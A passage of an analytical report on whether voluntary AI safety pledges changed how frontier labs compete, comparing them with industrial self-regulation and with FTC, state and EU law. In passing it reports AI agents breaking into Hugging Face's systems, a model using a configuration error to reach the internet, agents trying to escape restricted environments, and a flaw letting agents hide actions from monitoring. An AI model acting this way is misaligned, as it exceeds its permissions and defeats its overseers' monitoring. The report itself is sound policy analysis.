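None of this excuses a company that breaks the pledges it has already signed. The 2023 commitments and the Seoul commitments don't fix release dates or limit the number of models a company may build, and each Seoul signatory sets its own thresholds. A company can run its tests and publish its reports without a competitor's permission. Competition law can even punish companies for agreeing to be less careful. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars because they had worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

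The legal problem arises only when competitors promise one another to slow down or stop, and those are the agreements that would most change their incentives. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to order every frontier developer to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. A careful company would then not have to guess what its American rivals will do, although the law would not bind developers in China.

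## Have pledges changed how the companies compete?

Shared pledges have had little visible effect on how the leading AI companies compete. The companies kept racing to release models after they signed, and OpenAI apparently spent less time testing some of them. Several companies held back in the summer of 2026, mostly after an accident or a worrying test result of their own. In the clearest case of one company's safety promise affecting another's, Sam Altman matched an offer by Dario Amodei the same day, but that offer was not part of a shared pledge.

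### What would count as a change

A pledge has changed competition if it leads a company to accept a competitive disadvantage it would otherwise have avoided. The company might delay a model's release, test it for longer, withhold a finished product, move money from capabilities to safety, or warn rivals about dangers it would once have kept to itself. Publishing a policy doesn't count, because a company can do that without slowing down.

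It is hard to know what a company would have done without its pledges. Researchers would normally compare signatories with similar companies that didn't sign, but by May 2024 almost every leading American developer had signed either the 2023 commitments or the Seoul commitments. Those that hadn't, such as DeepSeek in China, differ from the signatories in too many other ways for a useful comparison.

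The signatories also face pressures besides their pledges. In 2026 OpenAI dealt with embarrassing incidents, a federal investigation and a lawsuit by California. It had also made promises to state attorneys general when it restructured. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argued that these promises cover decisions such as how to test an unreleased model and how soon to resume training after an incident. If OpenAI pauses its training, the reason may be those promises or the lawsuit rather than anything it signed at the White House.

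Comparing dates helps a little in judging whether a pledge changed what companies do. A pledge can't have caused a practice that began before it, although it may have helped the practice spread. If the practice began afterwards, the pledge is only one possible cause.

### Safety practices that spread after 2023

Outside testing before release is much more common than it was in early 2023, but it began before the first shared pledge. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it launched four months before it signed the 2023 commitments. Those first tests were limited. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the testers, then part of the Alignment Research Center, warned that they couldn't reliably judge the model OpenAI launched without testing its final version and training it further themselves. METR, which grew out of that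 team, called its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic informal and wanted agreements that guaranteed access.

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed formal agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to significant new models. Digital Watch's *OpenAI and Anthropic sign AI safety deals with US government* noted that regulators were then paying closer attention to the industry. California's legislature passed an AI safety bill the same week, though the governor later vetoed it. No law required the agreements, and *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes OpenAI's as voluntary, but both companies had good reason to show that they could cooperate without a law.

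By 2025, OpenAI had several outside testers for its o3 model, and its answer to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. The 2023 commitments may well have encouraged the growth in outside testing, since they included a promise of outside red-teaming. But neither government institute existed when the first companies signed, and without the institutes the companies would have had fewer testers to invite.

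A pledge deserves the most credit for information sharing. Four of the companies launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after promising to set up or join such a body, so they had probably been preparing it while they negotiated the pledge. Researchers had worried that antitrust law might limit cooperation on safety, and Ee and O'Brien suggested that the White House's endorsement could have helped by reassuring the companies' lawyers. However, sharing warnings puts a company at little disadvantage against its competitors.

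In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, although no pledge required them to. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some worrying behaviour, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models did less well at resisting jailbreaks.

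A competitor is a good tester because it has no reason to flatter. But the models that Anthropic and OpenAI tested for each other were already on sale, so neither company had to delay a release, and the tests did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the tests.

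The 2026 accord's promise of an outside auditor also had a precedent. In 2025 METR reviewed one of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. METR saw internal documents, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees.

| Practice | First shared pledge to include it | Example from before that pledge | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests before release | 2023 commitments | OpenAI's GPT-4, March 2023 | Government institutes, threat of state laws |
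| Organised sharing of warnings | 2023 commitments | None, though the Forum's founders had probably begun planning | Common interest in stopping attackers |
| Safety frameworks | Seoul commitments | Anthropic, September 2023 | EU code, California's law |
| Outside review of a company's internal safety work | 2026 accord | METR's review of Anthropic, 2025 | The incidents of 2026 |

Pledges may have mattered more to the companies that came later. A company with no outside testers in 2023 could learn from the pledges what the leaders considered normal. But the leaders are the ones competing for first place, and they mostly promised things at least one of them already did.

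### Less time for testing

OpenAI's tests seem to have become shorter after it signed a safety pledge. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Some o3 testers had less than a week. The newspaper's sources attributed the shorter tests to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. One GPT-4 tester said that testers found some of that model's dangerous abilities only after two months.

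OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. It also told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers received early versions of o3 as well as candidates for the final release, so their testing may not have been limited to the last few days.

The reply is reasonable but incomplete. Computers can now run some tests in a day that would have taken people weeks in 2022, and a developer that builds a new model on an old one doesn't have to start testing from scratch. But automation helps less with finding abilities that nobody thought to test for, which are presumably what the GPT-4 testers were finding in their third month.

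OpenAI had signed both the 2023 commitments and the Seoul commitments before it tested o3. It might have tested even less without them, but the pledges evidently didn't prevent a large cut in testing. The people who described the cut blamed competition.

Keeping the old schedule might not have been enough either. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (NPR, 2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems become more complex. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it was very hard to generalize from test results to other settings. A week of testing therefore probably gives less assurance about a system of many cooperating agents than it gave about a chatbot in 2023.

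### The pauses of 2026

The companies' most visible acts of restraint came within about six weeks of one another.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused part of its training for two weeks |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks |
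| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress, and Altman agrees |
| 15 September | Zuckerberg says Meta has delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns |
| About 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 28 September | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the 2026 accord |
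| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |

The accord can't have caused pauses that came before it. The companies are also unlikely to have acted in anticipation of it, because the idea came up at a dinner only days before the signing. The pauses had more direct causes. OpenAI's August pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Its September pause came after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic acted after disclosing that its own models had got into other organisations' systems during tests.

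Meta's reasons are less clear, since Zuckerberg described them only in general terms. He mentioned the delay while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together. If his account is complete, it supports his view that a company will sometimes hold back without any agreement. But a company can also blame safety for a delay it would have needed anyway.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest case for giving an older pledge some credit. Israel National News reported that OpenAI decided against releasing the model after concluding that it failed to meet the company's safety requirements. OpenAI had promised in Seoul to hold back models that were too risky. However, it had adopted its own framework before Seoul, and after the summer's publicity another incident would have been very damaging. It had also launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it was giving up an upgrade rather than its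 only flagship.

OpenAI's September pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. The best model of early September had been overtaken by the end of the month, so an 11-day delay matters, but a leading developer can usually survive it.

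Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, about two days into OpenAI's pause. The release shows that a company pausing alone can expect its rivals to keep releasing models. It doesn't show that Anthropic was taking advantage of the pause, because Anthropic must have finished the model well before then.

OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. In the repeated game between two developers, each stays careful because it can quickly see whether the other is still being careful. A rival that had stopped training in solidarity with OpenAI on 20 September, and relied on its announcements, would have kept its own training paused for those three weeks while OpenAI trained.

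METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups said on 22 October that they hadn't verified this, The Straits Times reported.

### An offer and a matching promise

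In his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei tried to slow the race by example. He was newly concerned that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked systems outside their task. He wrote that slowing down might give safety researchers "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and that they could use that time to greatly reduce the risk.

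He proposed three steps, which The Indian Express described. In the first, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. The second and third steps were the agreements among democratic countries and with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

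Altman replied the same day that he agreed on the need to pace frontier development and that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators with employee-like access. Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The same outlet's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man had endorsed the full plan, that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to expand.

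Altman had an obvious motive to respond. His company's agents had caused the incident that Amodei cited, so silence would have looked like refusal. Matching the offer was also fairly easy, since it was the step that affects the race least. Evaluators take up staff time and may publish awkward findings, but they don't stop a company from training its next model.

This is still better evidence for Amodei's "Race to the Top" than his own stories about recruits, because both promises were public and dated. One company raised its offer and its closest competitor followed within hours, without a shared text or government involvement. Amodei also thought embedded evaluators would make later agreements easier, since each company would know that someone was checking the others. That depends on whether the evaluators get the access the two men promised.

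### What Anthropic has delivered

Anthropic moved first, naming the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for such work. Critics have instead described the arrangement as a $1 billion payment to Accenture.

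Accenture was a questionable choice to evaluate Anthropic because the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture hopes to sell Claude to its clients, so it has less reason to embarrass Anthropic. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for the work.

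METR is a more convincing choice because it takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though it accepts free use of their models. On 15 October Anthropic said that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, and had begun talks with Hugging Face. It has therefore begun to deliver what Amodei promised about a month earlier.

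Control over what the evaluators publish has been the main difficulty. Amodei had said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors.

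Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's wording. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

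The companies also discussed barring evaluators from working inside two developers at the same time. This would protect trade secrets from competitors, but it would weaken a check meant to make competition safer, because an evaluator who had seen both companies from the inside would be best able to tell whether one was cutting corners.

### What OpenAI has delivered

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four respected organisations and gave each a narrow task.

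| Assessor | Task | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Covers one run in the first phase |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
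| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI is giving outside evaluators less access than Altman promised. Transluce, which will spend six weeks at the company from early December, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. A team of six from Apollo Research will stay for four months, under what its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

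In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz pointed out that, more importantly, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the main job Amodei had in mind. He also quoted Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why the auditors had to, given what Altman had promised.

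OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The terms also protect the assessors in some ways. Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted report to the OpenAI board committee that oversees safety. Apollo can say publicly how redactions affected its conclusions. This first pilot is much more useful than a press release because its evaluators are honest and can describe their limits.

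The programme may owe something to the 2026 accord. OpenAI said the programme supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Altman had promised evaluators 17 days before anyone signed the accord, and METR and other groups had worked with OpenAI for years. California sued OpenAI over its safety record the week of the announcement. The lawsuit may have made the company keener to announce something, but it probably didn't start the programme, because Reuters had described OpenAI's talks with evaluators a month earlier.

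The accord may even have made it easier for OpenAI to deliver less than Altman pledged, because the company can choose to be judged by the weaker joint commitment. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not Altman's pledge. The four narrow pilots plausibly satisfy the accord, which calls only for an independent evaluator, but they fall well short of the employee-like access Altman pledged.

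### Ten weeks before and after the accord

The ten-week periods before and after the accord run from 21 July to 8 December 2026. In September alone, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day after it signed the accord, and restricted access at first. Google had clearly built that model before the accord existed, and the signatories had probably built most of their other autumn models by then too, since a frontier model takes months to train and test.

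Even a complete count of releases would be of little use. Suppose the six signatories normally release eight significant models in ten weeks, and the releases are independent. They would release four or fewer about 10% of the time by chance, so even a fall by half would be weak evidence of a change. The earlier period was also unusual because it began soon after the break-in at Hugging Face and included several pauses, so a return to normal afterwards could look like acceleration.

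Spending plans change even more slowly. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had set their 2026 capital spending plans months before the accord, which only two of the four signed. Orders for chips and data centres are placed far in advance, so a signatory that changed its mind in October could do little to change its total spending for that year.

Amazon, Microsoft and Apple are a poor comparison group for the signatories. Amazon sells Anthropic's models, Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Apple relies on Google's Gemini. If the signatories slowed down, all three would have less to sell or build on, so they might appear to slow down too, which would hide an effect of the accord. Amazon and Microsoft also build their own models and might instead speed up to take customers from the signatories, which would exaggerate the effect.

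The best measurement of pace comes from METR, which analysed about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. On benchmarks, the company seemed to have made as much progress in one year as in the previous two. METR thought that help from AI explained much of the speed-up. Its researchers disagreed about some details, and Anthropic's redactions limited what they could publish.

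Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. He admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said that this work began well before Amodei promised embedded evaluators and was separate from that promise, so the report isn't evidence that Anthropic has kept it.

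METR studied only one company, Anthropic, and compared 2026 with 2025 rather than the weeks before and after the accord. But Anthropic had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments before the period METR studied, and its chief executive was calling for a slowdown during it. If the most publicly cautious of the large developers still doubled its speed, the pledges are unlikely to have slowed the race much.

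The accord wasn't written to slow competition. Its six signatories promised nothing about how often they would release models or how much they would spend, so all of them could keep their promises and go on launching and building as before. A better test of the accord's effect will come when an auditor or a board committee finds a serious problem shortly before a launch and the company has to decide whether to postpone it.

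## What makes an industry pledge hold?

Chemical makers, electricity companies and nuclear operators have each made joint pledges within their industries to do more than the law required, and researchers have had decades to check the results. The chemical and electricity schemes did little to reduce their members' average pollution. The nuclear scheme apparently made reactors safer, but it had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant.

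### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

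The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no required level of emissions, according to King and Lenox in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Members promised "ongoing reduction" of waste and decided for themselves how much to reduce. A company could have met that requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

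King and Lenox could check the results because American factories have to report their emissions of listed toxic chemicals to the government. They studied 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with those expected from a factory of the same size in the same branch of the industry. Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved no faster afterwards. In some calculations they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies.

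The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. A typical member could therefore have claimed great progress since signing, although companies that hadn't signed were making at least as much. More recently, the American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reported that members had cut the intensity of their sulphur oxide emissions by 39% since 2017. Again, we can't tell from that figure what the programme achieved without comparing it with the record of non-members.

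Even a comparison with non-members is tricky, because companies choose whether to join. A company that finds it hard to cut pollution may join to get help, and its slow progress would then make the programme look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to solve this by looking at each company's other factories. If Dow Chemical faces local pressure over a factory in New Jersey, it has more reason to join, and joining would also cover its Louisiana factory. But the pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly affect pollution in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to be due to the programme.

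In that early version of their study, which covered 2,735 factories from 1988 to 2001, membership in Responsible Care did not reduce pollution on average. In several calculations, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee rose by 7–9% relative to similar non-members. In the version they published in 2013, which covered 3,278 factories, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The method relies on the debatable assumption that what a company learns at one factory doesn't make it cheaper to clean up another. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution.

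For accidents, however, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three a year for every 100 factories, a reduction of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66.

If even the lower figure is right, the same codes, which carried no penalties, prevented accidents but not pollution. This is probably because an explosion stops production and injures the company's own staff, while emissions mostly harm other people. A weak AI pledge might well improve how developers guard their model weights, which they want to protect anyway. It would probably do less to prevent biological misuse, which would mostly harm people outside the company.

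### What outside audits added

The chemical industry then tried outside audits, a remedy that many people now propose for AI. According to a draft study, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), every member had to hire an accredited auditing firm from 2005 to inspect its headquarters and factories. All members had to pass by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years.

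In the final version of their study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 factories from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification through audits had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 factories over the same years and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

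The auditors' criteria probably explain much of this. Auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, and a factory could have an excellent system while its emissions rose. Audits may also have had little left to improve, since by 2002 laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988.

Audits can still help. The draft by Vidovic and colleagues notes that the two most systematic studies of a similar international standard, ISO 14001, found that certified factories cut their pollution more than uncertified ones. Andrew King, who had studied Responsible Care before it had audits, wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. But he also cited pressure from campaign groups or the threat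 of regulation, which gives companies a reason to care what the auditors find.

### Early and late joiners in the electricity industry

American electricity companies made a joint promise about greenhouse gases in the 1990s, when the Clinton administration was considering limits on emissions. Under the Climate Challenge programme, each company set its own target for 2000 and reported its progress every year to the Department of Energy. The department imposed no penalties for missing a target, and a company could leave at any time. The department acknowledged on its website that an effective voluntary effort might remove the need for a law.

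Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large companies that produced 61% of the country's electricity. They first estimated what made a company likely to join early, late or not at all, and then compared carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity. Members as a whole did no better than non-members. Companies that signed at the official launch in March 1995 cut their emissions more than non-members, but later signers did not.

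The early joiners had helped to negotiate the programme, faced more political pressure in their home states and had already spent more on pollution controls. The late joiners had different reasons to sign. Nine months after the launch, a campaign group listed Virginia Power among the worst polluters, partly because it hadn't joined. A company that saw this could protect its reputation by signing, and it had little to fear if it then did nothing. The department also announced in 1996 that members had already promised large cuts, so a newcomer could assume that nobody would miss its contribution.

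The comparison rests on fairly few late joiners. Only 18 of the 124 agreements came after the launch, although one agreement could cover several companies. Still, the pattern resembles the gap in scores between the July and September signatories of the 2023 commitments. In both cases, the first signatories were the companies the promise was written for, and many had begun to do what it required.

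### Why nuclear operators kept their promises

After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees concluded in a 1994 book that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. According to King and Lenox's summary, he attributed this to the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

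INPO could therefore be fairly gentle most of the time. An operator that ignored INPO's inspectors knew that they could go to the NRC, which had the power to stop it from selling electricity. The NRC benefited too, because INPO's inspectors understood the plants and could get operators to talk frankly.

| Scheme | Could outsiders measure results? | Who checked? | What happened to a laggard? | Effect |
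|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Yes, from compulsory emissions reports | Mostly the company itself | Gentle pressure from other members | None or worse on pollution, fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Yes | Accredited auditors, who checked management systems | It could lose its certificate | No measurable extra effect |
| Climate Challenge | Yes | Government, using companies' own reports | Nothing | Only early joiners improved |
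| INPO | Partly | Inspectors from the industry, then the NRC | The NRC could close the plant | Apparently safer plants |

The table suggests that a pledge needs a measurable result, a check by an informed outsider, and a serious penalty. King and Lenox reached much the same view, arguing that overseers have to come from outside the industry, so that they are unbiased, and have to know enough to judge each company. A regulator can impose the penalty even if it leaves most of the checking to the industry.

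Four schemes are too few to prove this, and INPO's success had other possible causes. INPO had few members, and regulation limited competition between them, so a nuclear operator that shut a reactor for repairs didn't lose its customers to a rival.

Like the nuclear industry, the AI industry has few leading companies, but the AI companies compete much harder. No federal agency can shut down a model as the NRC can shut down a reactor. AI also has nothing like the emissions reports that made the research on chemical companies possible. Those reports give emissions in pounds per year, but a model's ability to help with a biological attack is an estimate that depends on how hard the testers tried, and the test may be out of date by the next release. Researchers could therefore spend years arguing about whether an AI pledge had worked, even with full access to the companies' records.

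### A model in which only cheats are punished

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers can choose whether to make a safety commitment. In every round, each of two developers either takes safety precautions or skips them. Precautions cost money and slow a developer to a speed of 1, while skipping them allows a higher speed, *s*. The first developer to finish wins a large prize, but if it skipped precautions, it loses everything with probability *r*.

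Suppose the prize is so large that the other payoffs hardly matter. Two careless developers finish *s* times as fast as two careful ones, but have a probability *r* of losing their winnings. They do better than two careful ones if *s*(1 − *r*) is above 1, or equivalently if *r* is below 1 − 1/*s*. If *s* is 1.5, they do better when the risk is below about 33%.

When *r* is above 33%, both developers would be better off if both were careful. But a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless will still be careless until *r* reaches 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the race leads developers to take risks that leave them all worse off.

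Han and his colleagues argue that punishing all carelessness also stops developers from taking risks below 33%, where speed benefits them. They add a stage before the race in which two developers can agree to be careful. If both agree and one cheats, either the other developer or an outside institution slows the cheat down, but nobody punishes a developer that openly refused to agree.

Developers in the model then copy whichever strategies have earned the most. When the risk is low, most end up refusing to promise and racing ahead. When the risk is in the lower part of the middle range, the most common strategy is to promise, keep the promise and punish cheats. As the risk rises further, developers become careful even without an agreement. Voluntary promises thus make developers more careful in the range where the race would otherwise harm them, without slowing them down when the risk is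 low.

Developers gain nothing by refusing to make a promise in the middle range, because those that do make one are careful only towards each other, so a refuser never races against a careful opponent. Real developers can't easily be this selective, because each releases the same model into a market that contains both signatories and refusers. They would have to relax their safeguards for everyone, as some companies' clauses about rivals allow.

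Punishment also must not slow the developer that imposes it too much. In one of the model's cases, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher ends up faster. If punishing instead cuts the punisher's speed to 0, the cheat keeps moving, and some cheats survive. An outside institution avoids this problem because it isn't in the race.

For AI, the model's most important assumption is that every broken promise is detected. If observers catch a cheat with probability *p* and then cut its speed by 1, its average speed is roughly 1.5 − *p*, so it is still faster than a careful developer unless *p* is at least 0.5. This is only a rough extension of the model, but it fits the earlier worked example, where a penalty deters only in proportion to the chance of getting caught.

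The model also measures welfare by what the developers earn. In a disaster, a careless winner loses its own gains but nobody outside the race is hurt, so a 30% risk can count as worth taking. If the disaster also harmed the public, the acceptable risk would be much lower, and a developer that honestly refused to promise anything could still endanger everyone else.

### Deception law and the FTC

Consumer protection law is the oldest legal route for enforcing a voluntary promise in the United States. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A company can break it by making a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. If a developer falsely told customers that outside experts test every new model, the FTC could sue even though no law required the tests.

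A broken promise is harder to punish than a false statement of fact. A company that meant to keep its word in 2023 and changed its mind in 2026 didn't necessarily deceive anyone when it signed. The FTC would have a better case if the company kept advertising the promise after dropping it. The agency would also have to show that customers cared about the promise, which is easier if it concerns their data than if it concerns models that copy themselves.

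Penalties for a first offence are usually weak, because the FTC generally can't fine a company just for violating Section 5 of the FTC Act. It can obtain an order requiring the company to comply, and the company can then face large fines for breaking that order. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. Similarly, an AI developer caught breaking a vague pledge could be placed under an order that makes the pledge binding.

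On 30 September 2026, the day after the companies signed the accord, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating leading AI developers. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the investigation covers possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. The firm expected the FTC to compel documents and testimony from executives. The investigation could do more for detection than any of the pledges, since a company can limit what an auditor sees but can't simply refuse a valid legal demand.

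The FTC's chairman also helps run the accord's task force, which is considering how existing liability laws might apply to AI companies. The accord therefore has something like the regulator that backs INPO, though with much less power. Section 5 lets the FTC punish a developer for misleading people about a dangerous model, but it doesn't let the agency approve or reject a model based on how dangerous it is.

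### State laws on frameworks and audits

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026 and goes further than deception law. It requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. They also have to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and can't retaliate against staff who report catastrophic dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

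Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own safety framework risked only embarrassment, but now it is breaking the law. The incident reports and the protection for staff also raise the chance that someone will find out. But the company still writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The fine is also tiny by the industry's standards. OpenAI, with annual revenue of $40 billion, earns $1 million about every 13 minutes. The real penalty is larger than the fine, because a court could find several violations and losing a case would bring bad publicity. California sued OpenAI over its safety record in November, so developers have reason to expect the state to go to court. Even so, the fine alone would hardly deter a company that expected to lose first place in the market if it delayed.

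New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. This office may matter more than the higher fine, because a permanent staff reading safety frameworks and incident reports would make violations easier to spot.

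Audit laws work mainly through detection. Illinois already requires safety audits, so a company there can't avoid bad findings by declining to hire an auditor. California's October 2026 laws on validating auditors address a different weakness. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an auditor is competent or was chosen because it suits the company. Validation will help only if legislators, customers or insurers insist on a validated auditor. An audit report gives a prosecutor or an injured customer evidence that the company knew about a problem, though neither state's approach punishes a developer by itself.

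### The European code and its fines

The EU's code of practice has the strongest legal backing of the pledges. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion.

The Commission can ask a signatory that breaks the code how else it complies with the Act, though the breach is not in itself an offence. The Commission can also demand documents and test a model itself. If the model poses a serious risk, the Commission can restrict it or order the company to withdraw it from the European market. These last measures come closest to the punishment that Han and colleagues modelled, because they take away a developer's place in the race and not just its money.

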